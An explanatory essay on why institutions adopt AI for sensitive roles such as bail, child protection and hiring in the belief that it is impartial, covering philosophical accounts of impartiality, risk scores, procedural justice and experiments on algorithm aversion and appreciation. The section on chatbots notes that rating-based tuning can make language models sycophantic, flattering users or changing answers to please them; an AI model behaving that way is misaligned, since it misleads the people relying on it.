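# Why institutions adopt AI for sensitive roles in the belief that it is impartial

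## What it means to call a decision-maker impartial

Courts, welfare agencies, border forces and schools use artificial intelligence (AI) in sensitive roles, meaning roles that involve deciding about, or advising, people who can be seriously harmed and have little power to object. A judge setting bail may see a computed estimate of the chance that the defendant will reoffend. A child-protection office may use software to choose which families a social worker visits, and some schools give pupils a chatbot to confide in as they would in a counsellor. Institutions adopt AI for ordinary reasons such as cost and speed, but also for the moral reason that machines supposedly lack the favourites, prejudices and friendships that people have. Albania's government applied this idea to a cabinet post in 2025, with an AI "minister" meant to fight corruption. *Albania's AI-generated minister addresses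 parliament* (Semini, 2025) reports that the minister's first speech to parliament disclaimed any "personal ambition or interests".

An impartial decision-maker gives no weight to who a person is, or to their own ties with that person, except as far as the decision properly depends on these things. Perceived impartiality is the belief that a decision-maker is impartial, whether or not they are.

The definition of impartiality depends mostly on its last clause, and philosophers have tried to do without it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impartiality* (2002) describes a purely formal account by Bernard Gert, in which a decider is impartial in some respect, toward some group, exactly when it makes no difference to the decider's conduct which members of the group gain or lose. Impartiality is therefore always relative to a respect and a group. A professor on a hiring committee may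 be impartial between the candidates while greatly preferring her own children to other people's when it comes to care. John Stuart Mill's account is more demanding because it requires the decider to respond only to the considerations that ought to govern the case. This is closer to what people want from a judge, but applying it requires already knowing what those considerations are.

The encyclopedia also notes, following the philosopher Brad Hooker, that a rule can favour some people and still be applied impartially. For example, a rule that tells officials to put children first favours children. An official who applies it to every child except a neighbour's shows a different kind of partiality, which lies in how the rule is applied.

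### Rules, scores and chatbots

"Algorithm" is a broad word. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) uses it for any evidence-based formula or rule for forecasting, which would include a paper checklist. The systems used in sensitive roles work in quite different ways.

A fixed rule is a condition that people wrote down, such as "visit every family with two or more past reports". Anyone can read it and see why it applies to a given family.

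Developers build a scoring tool from records of past cases and their outcomes. A statistical procedure finds which recorded features were associated with an outcome, such as reoffending or child maltreatment, and produces a formula that uses a new person's record to estimate how likely that outcome is. This estimate, called a risk score, describes a group of similar people. If seven in ten people with a score of 0.7 reoffend, the tool is accurate, even though three do not.

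A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to predict the next word. Its answers change with the wording of the question, and they often differ even when the same question is repeated, because the software usually picks each word partly at random. Developers also tune these models on people's ratings of their answers, which can encourage sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter the user. The claim that AI is consistent is therefore doubtful for chatbots, although it is almost trivially true of software that applies a fixed rule.

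### Five things "objective" can mean

Someone who calls a machine objective may mean that it is impartial, consistent (it treats like cases alike), accurate, or independent (nobody can bribe or pressure it), or that it passes no moral judgment on the person in front of it. A machine can easily have one of these qualities and lack another.

A program that assigns shelter places by lottery is impartial, but it can't identify the family in most danger, and it can give opposite answers to two families in identical circumstances. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a parent who has promised an heirloom to one son several times, then flips a coin to decide between him and his brother. The parent has used an impartial procedure but wronged the son who was promised the heirloom.

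A decision-maker can be consistent without being impartial. For example, if the software that manages a housing queue has a rule that moves relatives of council staff to the front, it will consistently favor them.

A decision-maker can be accurate without being impartial. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness*, a bank's software learns from past loans that borrowers named Jamila tend to default. If that pattern is a coincidence, the software will be wrong about the next Jamila. But if the name correlates with race, and race with default, using the name makes the predictions more accurate while giving weight to who the applicant is.

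A parent cannot bribe an exam-marking program, so the program is independent. But if it learned to mark from the grades of teachers who favoured boys, it will favour boys too. And the people who configure it are still as open to bribes and threats as officials have always been.

A teenager who tells a chatbot about taking drugs need not fear its contempt, and may therefore tell it more. The chatbot can still get the medical facts wrong. People can also feel judged by a system that has no contempt for them. A mother who learns that she has a high risk score may feel judged, even though the score involves no opinion of her character.

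### The argument for adoption

Laid out in steps, the moral case for giving a machine a sensitive role runs like this:

1. Human decision-makers are biased.
2. A machine has no interests or prejudices.
3. So a machine's decisions are impartial.
4. So a machine should have the role.

The claim about people has good support. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on fairness cites work by Albright on judges who were free to depart from bail recommendations that rested on risk scores. They imposed cash bail against the recommendation more often for Black defendants than for white ones. Sunstein and Reisch (2025), in *In Praise of Computation*, add that human judgment is noisy, in the sense that it varies from case to case for no good reason. Algorithms do not have this fault, they argue, and are "often" free of cognitive biases as well. (The "often" matters.)

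A rule or scoring formula is impartial in the plain sense that it has no personal stake in the decision. It is harder to tell whether a language model is impartial, because it has learned from a great deal of prejudiced human writing. Moral philosophers have long imagined a judge with nothing at stake. In 1952 Roderick Firth described an "ideal observer" with no particular interests and no emotions, whose verdicts would define what is right. Critics replied that such an observer sounds indifferent, and that it is odd to trust the moral judgment of someone who cares about nothing. A similar worry applies to machines, since a system with no motive to cheat also has no motive to be fair.

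A machine's lack of motives doesn't make its decisions impartial. When people call a judge biased, they usually mean that the judge has a prejudice or an interest. A machine without motives can't be prejudiced, but its decisions are impartial only if they don't favor or disfavor anyone without good reason. The data, the choice of target, the threshold or the designers can still cause it to do so.

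The data are records of what officials noticed and wrote down, and officials will have noticed more about some people than about others. Deleting the column for a sensitive trait such as sex does not guarantee impartiality. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, whose work the same entry describes, imagine a hiring tool that has no information about sex and learns that a mathematics degree predicts success as a programmer. If society steers men into mathematics and women away from it, the tool has still learned something about sex.

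The target is the outcome a tool is built to predict. Child welfare agencies don't have data on which children were really in danger. They have records of reports, investigations and removals, and developers have to pick one of these as a stand-in. A tool that predicts removals perfectly is predicting what social workers will do, including their mistakes.

Then somebody sets a threshold, the score at which a family gets a visit. A lower threshold identifies more children in danger but also produces more false positives, families flagged although no child is in danger. Hellman, another of the scholars in the entry, points out that any balance between missing a child in danger and investigating a family needlessly expresses a value judgment about how bad each error is. The designers, or the officials who instruct them, make that judgment, like the other choices, and they do have interests and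 prejudices.

The last step, from "impartial" to "should have the role", needs a further assumption: that impartiality is most of what the role demands. Some decisions owe the person a chance to contest the result and be heard, as Citron argues. Calo and Citron add that lawmakers hand certain decisions to agencies because of the agencies' expertise, and that this justification weakens if software does the deciding. (If the software is more accurate, perhaps it supplies the expertise. The encyclopedia leaves that open.)

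A careful advocate can claim only that a particular machine is less biased than the particular people it would replace, and no worse in other ways that matter. This is a much better argument than inferring impartiality from the fact that the decision-maker is a machine, but it requires measuring both the machine and the people.

### One rule, two groups

Decisions can favor one group over another even when no part of the system is prejudiced. In an invented example, a child-protection agency covers two groups of 1,000 families, and 100 families in each group have a child in danger. The agency applies the same rule to everyone, flagging each family with two or more past reports.

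| | Group that uses more public services | Other group |
|---|---|---|
| Families with a child in danger | 100 | 100 |
| Of these, flagged | 60 | 60 |
| Safe families | 900 | 900 |
| Of these, flagged (false positives) | 180 (20%) | 45 (5%) |
| All flagged families | 240 | 105 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 60 of 240, or 25% | 60 of 105, or 57% |

The rule finds endangered children equally well in both groups, but a safe family in the first group is four times as likely to be flagged, and three out of four flags in that group are mistakes. This is probably because families who use clinics, housing offices and benefit centres meet more officials, any of whom might file a report, so reports can accumulate even if nobody dislikes these families.

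The rule is impartial by Gert's test, because the agency applies it the same way regardless of which group gains or loses. It is not impartial by Mill's test, because the number of reports partly measures contact with public services, which in this example has nothing to do with danger. An official who calls the rule impartial and a parent who calls it biased could therefore both be using the words correctly.

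Both gaps arise from using reports to measure danger, and a better measure could close them together. Computer scientists have proved that some common measures of fairness conflict when an outcome is more frequent in one group than in another, but here danger is equally common in both groups. A quick fix would be to require three reports for families in the group that uses more services. That would spare some safe families, but it would probably miss more of the 100 endangered ones, and the rule a family faced would depend on its group. Some philosophers accept different rules for different groups. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's fairness entry, Long argues for separate thresholds where a mistake harms one group more than another.

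What a flag leads to also matters. An offer of free childcare would benefit the 180 safe families who were flagged, but an investigation that could end with the removal of a child would give them a serious grievance.

### What people want from a procedure

Impartiality is only part of what people consider when they judge whether an authority treated them fairly. The psychologist Gerald Leventhal proposed the standard list of six criteria in 1980, and *What Is Procedural Justice?* (Tyler, 1988) defines and tests them.

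Consistency, or similar treatment across people and over time, is the criterion that rules and scores most clearly meet. But consistency limits discretion, and Tyler cites the argument that magistrates can fit a sentence to the individual defendant only if they are free to give very different sentences for the same crime. Bias suppression means preventing favouritism and other outside biases. A machine is good at avoiding favouritism, but how well it avoids the other biases depends on its data and design. Accuracy varies from system to system, but Dietvorst and colleagues cite an analysis of 136 studies of human health and behaviour in which algorithms outperformed human forecasters by 10% on average.

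The other criteria depend mostly on the institution around the machine. Correctability means that there are ways to put a wrong decision right. Software does not provide an appeal, and an appeal against a score is hard to win if nobody can explain the score. Representation means that the people affected have a part in the process. A tool that reads only old records gives them no part, while a chatbot takes in what they type but may not give it proper weight. Ethicality means conformity with general standards of morality, and no machine can meet this criterion if one of those standards is that a human being should decide.

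Tyler studied which criteria matter in practice by analysing interviews with 652 people in Chicago about a recent experience with the police or the courts. Seven factors independently contributed to their judgments of fairness, including bias, honesty, the quality of the decision, the chance to have errors corrected and how motivated the authorities were to be fair. In the argument for adoption, a machine's great strength is its lack of motives, and this result suggests that people also want an authority that tries to be fair.

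### Aversion and appreciation

Psychologists use the term algorithm aversion for preferring a human's judgment to an algorithm's even when the algorithm does at least as well. The term describes a preference, not a belief about which is more impartial. Dietvorst and colleagues had participants forecast real outcomes, such as how well business students had done on their course, and then choose whether a statistical model's forecasts or a human's (in most of the studies, their own) would determine their bonus. People who had watched the model perform, and so had seen it make mistakes, were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it beat the human.

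Algorithm appreciation is the tendency to give advice more weight when it is said to come from an algorithm than from a person. *Algorithm appreciation* found this tendency among lay people who estimated quantities from a picture or forecast the popularity of songs. The tendency was weaker when people chose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. Experienced forecasters relied on the algorithm less than lay people did, which reduced their accuracy.

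The two findings are compatible. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), a meta-analysis of 163 studies with 82,078 participants, found that people preferred AI when they thought it more capable than humans and saw no need for a decision tailored to the individual. That preference was small, at 0.27 standard deviations. In all other cases people preferred humans, by 0.50 standard deviations. Most people would want someone to look at their particular case in counselling, child protection and sentencing, so aversion to AI is the default to expect in those roles. A person can also believe that a machine is perfectly impartial and still prefer a human, perhaps hoping that the human will favour them a little.

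## Experiments: when people see algorithms as more impartial than humans

In 2022 business researchers in Ireland, Canada and New Zealand found that people rated a machine as more impartial than a person but still preferred the person. The finding came from the first of their three online experiments on who should hand out scarce resources such as jobs and loans.

About 120 participants imagined applying to two companies. At one, an experienced human resources manager would use personal judgment to decide whether to hire them. At the other, a sophisticated AI program would decide using large amounts of data. Participants moved a slider to show which procedure they thought was more impartial, from −10 for the human to +10 for the AI. The average was 4.18, a large gap by psychology's usual standards (0.81 standard deviations). Yet 76.7% wanted the human to decide if the decision was about them.

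One likely reason is that they expected to do better with the human manager. When asked which procedure gave them the better chance of getting the job, participants leaned towards the manager by an average of 2.68 points. One objected that a machine would not take "my charm" into account. Among the minority who chose the AI, 93% said they did so because it was less biased.

The slider is a limited measure of belief. It compares two procedures, so someone who thinks both are badly biased can still rate the AI as much more impartial. The answers also varied a lot (the standard deviation was 5.20), and some people presumably rated the human as more impartial. The descriptions may also have favored the AI, since "personal judgment," unlike "large amounts of data," brings bias to mind.

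### When people expect the human to be biased

The same researchers then told 369 people that the human was biased. For each of four decisions (hiring, layoffs, university admission and loans), participants chose between a human who preferred certain demographic groups and a computer program that ignored demographics. Of those told that they had the characteristics the human liked, 63% chose the human, compared with 19% of those told that they lacked them. A third group was told that the human was biased but not in which direction, and 63% of that group chose the program.

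Self-interest doesn't obviously explain the third group's choice. Suppose the program gives every applicant a 50% chance of a loan, while the human gives favoured applicants 70% and everyone else 30%. An applicant who is equally likely to be in either group has a 50% chance with both deciders. The people who chose the AI may have disliked the gamble, suspected the bias would work against them, or disapproved of discrimination. The experiment can't show which of these motives they had. But more than a third of the people the human would have favoured turned the advantage down, so at least some of them seem to have cared about something besides their own chances.

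This experiment shows what people want if a program really is impartial. The scenario told them the program was impartial, so the experiment doesn't show that they would believe this without being told.

In the last of the three experiments, 318 people imagined being a retail manager who was applying for a better job. Half read that they worked for a prestigious store and that people in the industry respected them. The others read that their store was insignificant and that people looked down on them. Everyone could choose to be interviewed by the store's current manager or by an AI, and the interviewer would make the hiring decision. In the respected group, 19.3% chose the AI, compared with 41.4% in the other group.

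Feeling looked down on doubled the share of people who chose the AI, but most people in that position still chose the human. The reason for the shift is also a little unclear. On five-point scales, the people who imagined low status rated impartiality as only slightly more important to their choice than the respected group did (4.03 against 3.74). They were also more inclined to think that the other candidates outclassed them (3.20 against 2.20), and some of them may have chosen the AI more out of embarrassment than concern about prejudice.

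A separate set of experiments, with participants from Amazon's online task marketplace Mechanical Turk, used a subtler cue, the sex of the human evaluator. In one experiment, 76 unemployed women could earn a 50-cent bonus if an evaluator rated their chances of finding work above those of another participant. They could choose an algorithm or a human research assistant, whom the researchers described to some as a man and to others as a woman. In another, 164 women imagined applying for their dream job and made a similar choice. The women chose the algorithm much more often when the alternative was a man, even though nobody told them he was prejudiced. Men also chose it somewhat more often when the alternative was a woman, but the difference was smaller and could have been due to chance.

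Chugunova and Luhan (2024), in *Ruled by robots*, tested whether the same thing happens when people divide real money. Their 212 participants, nearly all students, earned money from a coin toss, a counting task and a reasoning puzzle. The researchers put them in pairs and let them choose whether a human with no stake in the result or an algorithm would redistribute the pair's earnings. The algorithm drew on a survey of 506 people about fair ways to split such earnings, and it picked each answer as often as the respondents had. For example, when only one person in a pair had earned anything from the counting task, 76% of respondents would have left those earnings alone, so the algorithm did that 76% of the time.

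To make favouritism possible, everyone first picked which of two paintings they preferred. In some sessions, the human decider could see who shared their preference. In older experiments, even such a trivial tie was enough to make people favour their own group.

The table gives the share of people (or, for the earnings, of choices) that went to the algorithm in all these experiments.

| Decision | Human seems likely to favour the participant | Human seems likely to be against the participant |
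|---|---|---|
| Hiring, layoffs, admission and loans (imagined) | 37% | 81% |
| Job interview (imagined) | 19% | 41% |
| Unemployed women with a bonus at stake | 39% (female evaluator) | 66% (male evaluator) |
| Women applying for a dream job (imagined) | 25% | 46% |
| Earnings, in Chugunova and Luhan | 63% (same painting) | 65% (other painting) |

Apart from the effect of earnings, the share of participants choosing the algorithm rose by 21 to 44 percentage points when they expected a human's partiality to hurt them. The effect was largest where the researchers stated the bias outright. But the baseline shares differ so much that a single figure for "preference for algorithms" would be meaningless.

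The result for earnings is harder to interpret. Participants chose the algorithm 63% of the time even when the human knew nothing about the paintings, so fear of favouritism can't be the main reason they liked it. Perhaps they did not expect a stranger to cheat them over a painting. The study was also too small to detect anything less than a medium-sized effect. Participants may also have preferred the pooled opinion of several hundred people to the opinion of one. Chugunova and Luhan doubt that this was to avoid the risk of an eccentric individual, because participants' attitudes to risk did not predict their choices.

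Participants who thought that humans find it easy to be unbiased were somewhat more likely to choose a human, though the statistical evidence is weak. Those who had earned more than their partner through effort or talent were also somewhat more likely to choose a human.

### Impartial compared with whom?

In the last experiment with women, 288 participants imagined applying for a new role at their own company. The researchers directly measured what they called "relative algorithmic objectivity", which is a participant's rating of the algorithm's objectivity minus her rating of the human's. The average was 0.60 when the human was a male manager and −0.27 when the human was a female manager, meaning that the women rated the algorithm as slightly less objective than another woman.

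People seem to compare the machine with whichever person they have in mind, rather than simply regarding machines as impartial. The evidence is weak, though, because the difference between the two conditions just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.061). The women also leaned towards the human in both conditions, at 3.52 and 3.02 on a seven-point scale with a midpoint of 4.

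A much larger experiment supports the same idea. The University of Exeter's *Thinking about AI can make people more critical of human decision-makers* describes a survey by Florian Stoeckel and colleagues of more than 11,000 people in eight European countries. Respondents rated how likely they were to face discrimination when applying for a public-sector job if AI made the decision and if human recruiters did, with the two questions in random order. They worried less about AI if they had first thought about human recruiters, and more about human recruiters if they had first thought about AI.

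Participants in this experiment learned nothing about how an AI system performs; the questions only changed what they compared it with. In the University of Exeter's *Drawing attention to the limitations of human decision making*, Stoeckel therefore warns that people who want the public to accept AI may dwell on human failings instead of showing that a particular system is fair. Human bias is only the first premise in the argument for adopting AI, but it appears that this premise alone can make the conclusion more attractive.

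If people turn to machines because they expect humans to be biased, then groups with more reason to distrust judges should be more open to AI judges. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) summarises some evidence of this from Kim and Peng's 2024 American study. People generally preferred human judges, but racial and ethnic minorities approved of AI judges more than the majority did. People can also distrust AI, however. *The Consistency-Acceptability Divergence of LLMs in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025) lists research on trust in judges across racial and ethnic groups, in which people trusted judges who relied on their own expertise more than judges who used AI. One of their concerns was that AI would amplify existing biases.

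### Impartial but unfair

Tyler's interviews in Chicago showed that people judge fairness by more than impartiality. Which decision-maker they prefer also depends on what they hope to gain. Someone can therefore think a machine is impartial but unfair, or think it is fair and still not want it to decide.

Lee (2018), in *Understanding perception of algorithmic decisions*, predicted that people would think algorithms fairer than managers in tasks that call for human skills, because algorithms seem impartial and those tasks leave the most room for human bias. In the experiment, 228 people each read about one decision at work, made by either a manager or an algorithm, and rated its fairness from 1 to 7.

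The prediction failed badly. For choosing job applicants to interview, the manager scored 5.78 and the algorithm 4.20. For evaluating staff from recordings of their calls with customers, the scores were 6.11 and 3.39. Trust showed a similar gap, with 5.00 for the manager and 2.48 for the algorithm on the evaluation task. The two tasks that Lee classed as mechanical produced no reliable difference. Assigning maintenance work in a factory scored 6.21 for the manager and 5.90 for the algorithm, and calling café staff in at short notice scored 3.96 and 3.61. (People disliked the short notice whoever was responsible for it.)

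The participants' explanations show why a reputation for impartiality did not help the algorithm more. Many of them considered it unbiased. One described the scheduling algorithm as "probably more impartial than a person would be" but worried that it would overlook an employee who was under stress. In the hiring and evaluation tasks, participants mainly complained that an algorithm couldn't do the job because it would look for keywords, miss qualities that are hard to quantify, or misunderstand a tone of voice. They tended to assume that a manager with the authority to evaluate staff was qualified to do it, and few of them mentioned the manager's possible biases.

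Newman and colleagues reached a related conclusion in 2020 with experiments on hiring and layoffs. People thought algorithmic decisions were less fair because they believed an algorithm reduces a person to a few measurable features and can't put those features in context. This complaint differs from one about bias, because people would still object to an algorithm that impartially reduced everybody to the same few numbers.

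People in these experiments may have just been guessing that the algorithm would make worse decisions. Mok, Nanda and Anderson (2023) ruled this out in *People Perceive Algorithmic Assessments as Less Fair and Trustworthy* by making the human's and the algorithm's decisions identical. They showed 179 people ten loan applicants, each with a prediction of whether the applicant would repay. About half the participants thought the predictions came from a credit analyst, and the rest thought they came from a statistical model. After each prediction, participants learned whether the applicant had repaid. Four of the ten predictions were wrong, all about applicants who did repay.

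Participants rated the model as less fair than the analyst by 0.33 standard deviations. They also found it harder to understand, by 0.41, and were less willing to have their own bank use it, by 0.53. The model and the analyst performed equally well, so performance can't explain these differences.

Participants rated the model and the human about equally on impartiality until they saw the first error, after which a gap opened. This resembles Dietvorst and colleagues' finding that seeing a model make a forecasting error put people off using it, but here the effect extends to fairness.

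In half the cases, Mok and colleagues arranged the errors so that all of them fell on women. The model then lost more of its reputation for fairness than the analyst did after the first error, by 0.43 standard deviations. One participant called the model sexist, while two people who saw the analyst make the same biased predictions praised the analyst as fair. When the errors fell equally on men and women, the gap was not statistically significant, but it pointed the same way, and with so few participants it is hard to be sure that biased errors really made a difference. (Rating a decision as unfair is also different from being angry about it, and people are often less angry about discrimination when an algorithm is responsible.)

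### Tasks with a right answer

The most favourable results for algorithms come from tasks where impartiality hardly matters. In *Algorithm appreciation*, lay people favoured algorithmic advice for estimates and forecasts, including forecasts of a song's popularity and of romantic attraction. Other researchers had predicted that they would favour human advice. A forecast of a song's popularity does not give anyone a job or take one away, so a forecaster has little opportunity to play favourites, and people who trust an algorithm to make it are mostly judging its accuracy.

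The large meta-analysis of AI aversion and appreciation fits this interpretation. MIT Sloan's examples of tasks where people tend to prefer AI are forecasting a product's sales and identifying the period of a painting, which are very different from decisions about a family or a defendant.

People can also prefer algorithms for their practical benefits, without believing they are impartial. Brookings' *When do consumers prefer algorithmic versus human decisionmakers* describes a survey experiment in which people chose an algorithm 52.2% of the time, and their choices depended strongly on cost, speed and accuracy. Another team ran three experiments on finance and dating with 1,192 people and found little sign that people reject algorithms by default. Their responses depended on how much they expected to benefit and whether they kept some control over the decision. In *OK Computer*, online workers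 could pay to have either a human recruiter or an algorithm evaluate them, with the same information available to both. They thought the human recruiter was more prone to error.

People therefore sometimes choose an algorithm for reasons other than its perceived impartiality. An agency's clients may be content with automated decisions just because they are tired of waiting.

### How far the results carry

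These experiments can isolate causes because the researchers randomly assign what each participant reads. They are much weaker evidence of how people behave when something serious depends on the choice. Most participants only imagined the decision. Where money was involved, the sums were small: 50 cents for the unemployed women, and an average of €8.72 for 45 minutes in Chugunova and Luhan's experiment. Someone facing eviction might care more about impartiality, or might insist on a human who could be persuaded.

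The samples are also narrow. The participants in Lee, in Mok and colleagues and in the experiments with women came from Mechanical Turk, and many recruits dropped out or failed attention checks. In the dream-job experiment, the researchers recruited 1,100 people and analysed the answers of 390. Those who remained are probably more careful than the average person. They are also used to having software allocate and check their work, which could make them more comfortable with algorithms or more wary of them.

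The settings also don't match sensitive roles very closely. An applicant who is turned down for a job or loan can usually try elsewhere, but a parent under investigation or a person seeking asylum can't choose who decides their case. These experiments study the people subject to the decisions. The officials who buy a system may have quite different beliefs about it, and they don't bear the consequences if it is wrong.

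Another problem is that these experiments may not reflect how people see the AI they use now. Lee collected data in 2016, and the later experiments mostly described the technology in a few sentences, as "an algorithm", "a statistical model" or "a computer program". People who now use a chatbot every day can draw on their own impressions of it, including its mistakes and flattery. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) analysed 440 results from 76,142 people over two decades and found a small average aversion to AI among consumers, of 0.21 standard deviations. They describe this resistance as rapidly changing and often an artefact of how researchers study it. Reactions depended on the field and even on the label researchers gave the AI.

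### Do the findings hold for language models?

There is little direct evidence on whether people see a chatbot as more impartial than a human decision-maker. Stoeckel and colleagues asked about "AI" in general, and respondents could have pictured anything from a CV scanner to a chatbot. The finding that people compare the machine with a particular human probably applies to chatbots too, since it does not depend on how the machine works. It is less certain that people would rate a chatbot as highly for impartiality, because it talks like a person, and a user who has seen one change its answer to please them has good reason to doubt that it treats everyone alike.

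*Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (Bo, Mok and Anderson, 2026) tested eight language models in place of human participants. When asked to rate trustworthiness across various tasks, the models rated human experts above algorithms, much as people do. But when they were shown how a human expert and an algorithm had performed and had to bet on one of them, they chose the algorithm disproportionately often, even when it had clearly done worse.

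The job applicants in 2022 did nearly the reverse, rating the AI as more impartial but choosing the human. The comparison is loose, because trustworthiness and impartiality are different things, but in both cases the rating was a poor guide to the choice. If an agency used a language model to weigh a caseworker's opinion against a risk score, the model might favour the score while describing the caseworker as more trustworthy.

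People also don't always treat machines as their beliefs would suggest. If they think a machine is consistent and hard to fool, they should cheat less when one checks on them. Protte and Mir Djawadi (2025) tested this in a laboratory experiment, *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors*. Participants privately saw a random number and earned more money for reporting a higher one. Either a human or a machine then checked the report and could fine them if it was false. When participants knew how the checking worked, they cheated about as much under either. When the rules were unclear, they cheated more under the machine, and tended either to report honestly or to claim the maximum.

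Protte and Mir Djawadi cite earlier research by Cohn and colleagues, in which people who intended to cheat preferred to deal with a machine. These people probably preferred it because a machine wouldn't judge them morally. So some people may welcome a machine for this reason, whether or not they also think it impartial.

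## Choices with real stakes, and opinion surveys

In 2025, some applicants for call-centre jobs in the Philippines could choose whether a human or an AI would interview them, and 78% chose the AI. They were choosing only who would ask the questions. A human recruiter still decided whether to hire them, and the firm told them so. Their preference therefore doesn't necessarily contradict the 2022 online experiments, in which most people who imagined applying for a job wanted the human.

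The choice was part of a field experiment, meaning one run inside a working organisation on people who are there for their own reasons. In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) worked with a recruitment firm and randomly divided 67,056 applications into three groups. About 60% got an AI interviewer, 20% got a human, and 20% got a choice between the two. The AI was a language model with a synthetic voice. It disclosed at the start of the call that it was artificial and followed the same interview guide as the recruiters.

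### Why applicants chose the AI

Jabarian and Henkel suggest that convenience may be a primary reason, because the AI could interview people whenever they liked, even straight after the invitation. *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?*, an article from Jabarian's business school, Chicago Booth, adds two possible reasons: applicants may have seen the AI as more objective, and its interviews were more standardised. The experiment doesn't separate these reasons, but some of its details offer clues.

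Of those who applied online, 82% chose the AI, compared with 69% of those who walked into one of the firm's offices. Walk-in applicants had already made the trip, so they had less to gain from a call at any hour, which fits the convenience explanation. The way the choice was offered may also have contributed to the gap. The AI phoned online applicants who hadn't replied to the offer of a choice, explained how it worked and asked them to choose, whereas human recruiters asked the walk-in applicants. People probably find it easier to pick the AI when they are already talking to it. Still, more than two thirds of walk-in applicants chose the AI when a human recruiter asked.

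Convenience would fit the survey experiment that Brookings described, by Bambauer and Risch, in which speed was one of the things that swayed people.

Enthusiasm for AI explains only a little of the preference for the AI interviewer. Among survey respondents who expected AI to affect them positively at work, 77% chose the AI interviewer, compared with 65% of those who expected it to affect them negatively.

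Applicants who chose the AI also did slightly worse on the firm's standardised tests, scoring 3.14 out of 6 for language against 3.37 for those who chose a human. Perhaps they doubted that they would impress a recruiter, like the people in the 2022 experiments who imagined having low status. Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* describes a follow-up paper by Jabarian and Reshidi in which applicants choose the interviewer they expect to make them look stronger. In their model, an employer who treats the choice as a sign of ability hires more accurately, but weaker applicants end up worse off than if they had no choice. A welfare agency could harm claimants in a similar way if it drew conclusions from their requests for a human caseworker.

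### Discrimination, hiring and retention

The firm emailed a survey to 19,200 applicants, and 14% completed it. Among those who had the AI interviewer, 3.30% reported gender discrimination, compared with 5.98% of those who had a human. The difference is statistically significant but involves very few people. In the human group, 22 respondents reported discrimination, and about 12 would have at the AI group's rate. Both groups rated the fairness of their interviews about equally, which isn't surprising, since about 95% of respondents reported no discrimination.

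These are also reports of how applicants felt, so they don't show how often recruiters actually discriminated. Because recruiters made the hiring decisions in every group, the AI could only remove bias that arose in the interview itself.

The hiring results favoured the AI, which most of the firm's recruiters had not expected. The table gives the share of all applicants in each group who reached each stage.

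| | Human interviewer | AI interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Received a job offer | 8.70% | 9.73% |
| Started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% |
| Still employed a month later | 4.62% | 5.42% |

Jabarian and Henkel's 2026 revision of *Voice AI in Firms* adds that the extra hires did not lower productivity. It attributes the gains mainly to consistency. The median AI interview covered nine of the firm's 14 topics and the median human interview covered five, partly because recruiters ended more interviews early when an applicant failed a requirement. This supports the claim that machines are consistent, at least when they have a script to follow, but it offers little evidence about whether they are impartial.

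Not everyone was happy to talk to it. About 5% of the AI interviews ended because the applicant refused to continue with an AI, and another 7% had technical failures. (Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post at the firm after the study. The firm had no part in the analysis.)

The main lesson for sensitive roles is that people who would not want a machine to decide their case may be quite content for one to collect the facts, provided a person makes the decision. Even that is uncertain, because an interview for an entry-level job is much less frightening than one about whether your children are safe at home.

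### Do women finish more applications when AI evaluates them?

Avery, Leibbrandt and Vecci (2024), in *Does Artificial Intelligence Help or Hurt Gender Diversity?*, tested how job applicants respond when AI evaluates them. In late 2021 they advertised a real job for a web developer in the United States, and 726 people applied, about three quarters of them men. The researchers invited every applicant to answer five interview questions in writing. A randomly chosen group read that AI software would evaluate their answers, the rest read that a hiring team would, and the application was otherwise identical.

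Women became much more likely to finish, and men less likely. The software's maker marketed it as unbiased, but the invitation did not mention this, so the women were acting on their own assumptions. In a separate survey of 129 technology workers, women expected more bias against themselves from a hiring team than from AI, while men expected no difference.

Their fear of human bias was reasonable. Avery and her co-authors had professional evaluators score the applications. The evaluators scored women substantially lower than men when they could see the names, and equally when they couldn't.

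A larger experiment did not replicate this result, which had been the best evidence that belief in a machine's impartiality changes what people do when a job depends on it. Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026), in *A Brave New World of Hiring*, advertised three technology jobs in 2024 and invited 2,535 applicants to record answers to interview questions. As before, they told applicants either that AI would evaluate the recordings or that a hiring team would. This time, what applicants were told made no significant difference for women or men.

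| Share who completed the interview | Told that a hiring team evaluates | Told that AI evaluates |
|---|---|---|
| Women, 2021–22 | 52% | 69% |
| Men, 2021–22 | 60% | 48% |
| Women, 2024 | 38% | 37% |
| Men, 2024 | 43% | 40% |

(The 2024 figures are estimates that adjust for the job.)

In the first experiment, AI evaluation raised women's completion rate relative to men's by 27 to 30 percentage points. That estimate was imprecise because only about 170 of the applicants were women. The 2024 data are compatible with an effect of at most about 10 points in women's favour.

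Perhaps the first result was partly luck. Opinions may also have changed, since chatbots became widely familiar between the two experiments. Or the recording may have put people off so much that they hardly cared who evaluated it. Only 40% of those invited to record an interview did so, while 85% of a comparison group clicked a link to confirm they were still interested. But a recording exposes a woman's voice or face to a human evaluator, so if women were worried about prejudice, the AI should have appealed to them more in 2024 rather than less.

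Both experiments record what people did about a real job rather than an imagined one. But each applicant heard about only one evaluator and could choose only whether to complete the application. Someone who completed an application that AI would evaluate may have needed the work, and didn't necessarily prefer AI to a human evaluator.

### Changing the officials and keeping the machine

If people turn to machines because they distrust human officials, their view of a machine should depend on who the officials are. Researchers can test this by describing different officials while keeping the machine the same.

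The theory of representative bureaucracy holds that people view a public service more favourably when its officials share their background. Miller and Keiser (2021) applied this theory to automated traffic enforcement in *Representative Bureaucracy and Attitudes Toward Automated Decision Making*. *Humans or Machines*, a conference paper on the same question, describes a mock local news story about an intersection where drivers keep running the red light and causing accidents. In the story, the city can rely on police officers or on a camera.

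Black respondents viewed automation more favourably, relative to the police, when the police force did not resemble them. The makeup of a police force doesn't affect how well a camera works, so the respondents must have been reacting to the officers. The women in the experiments on male and female managers made the same kind of comparison, but here it concerns a public authority with the power to punish.

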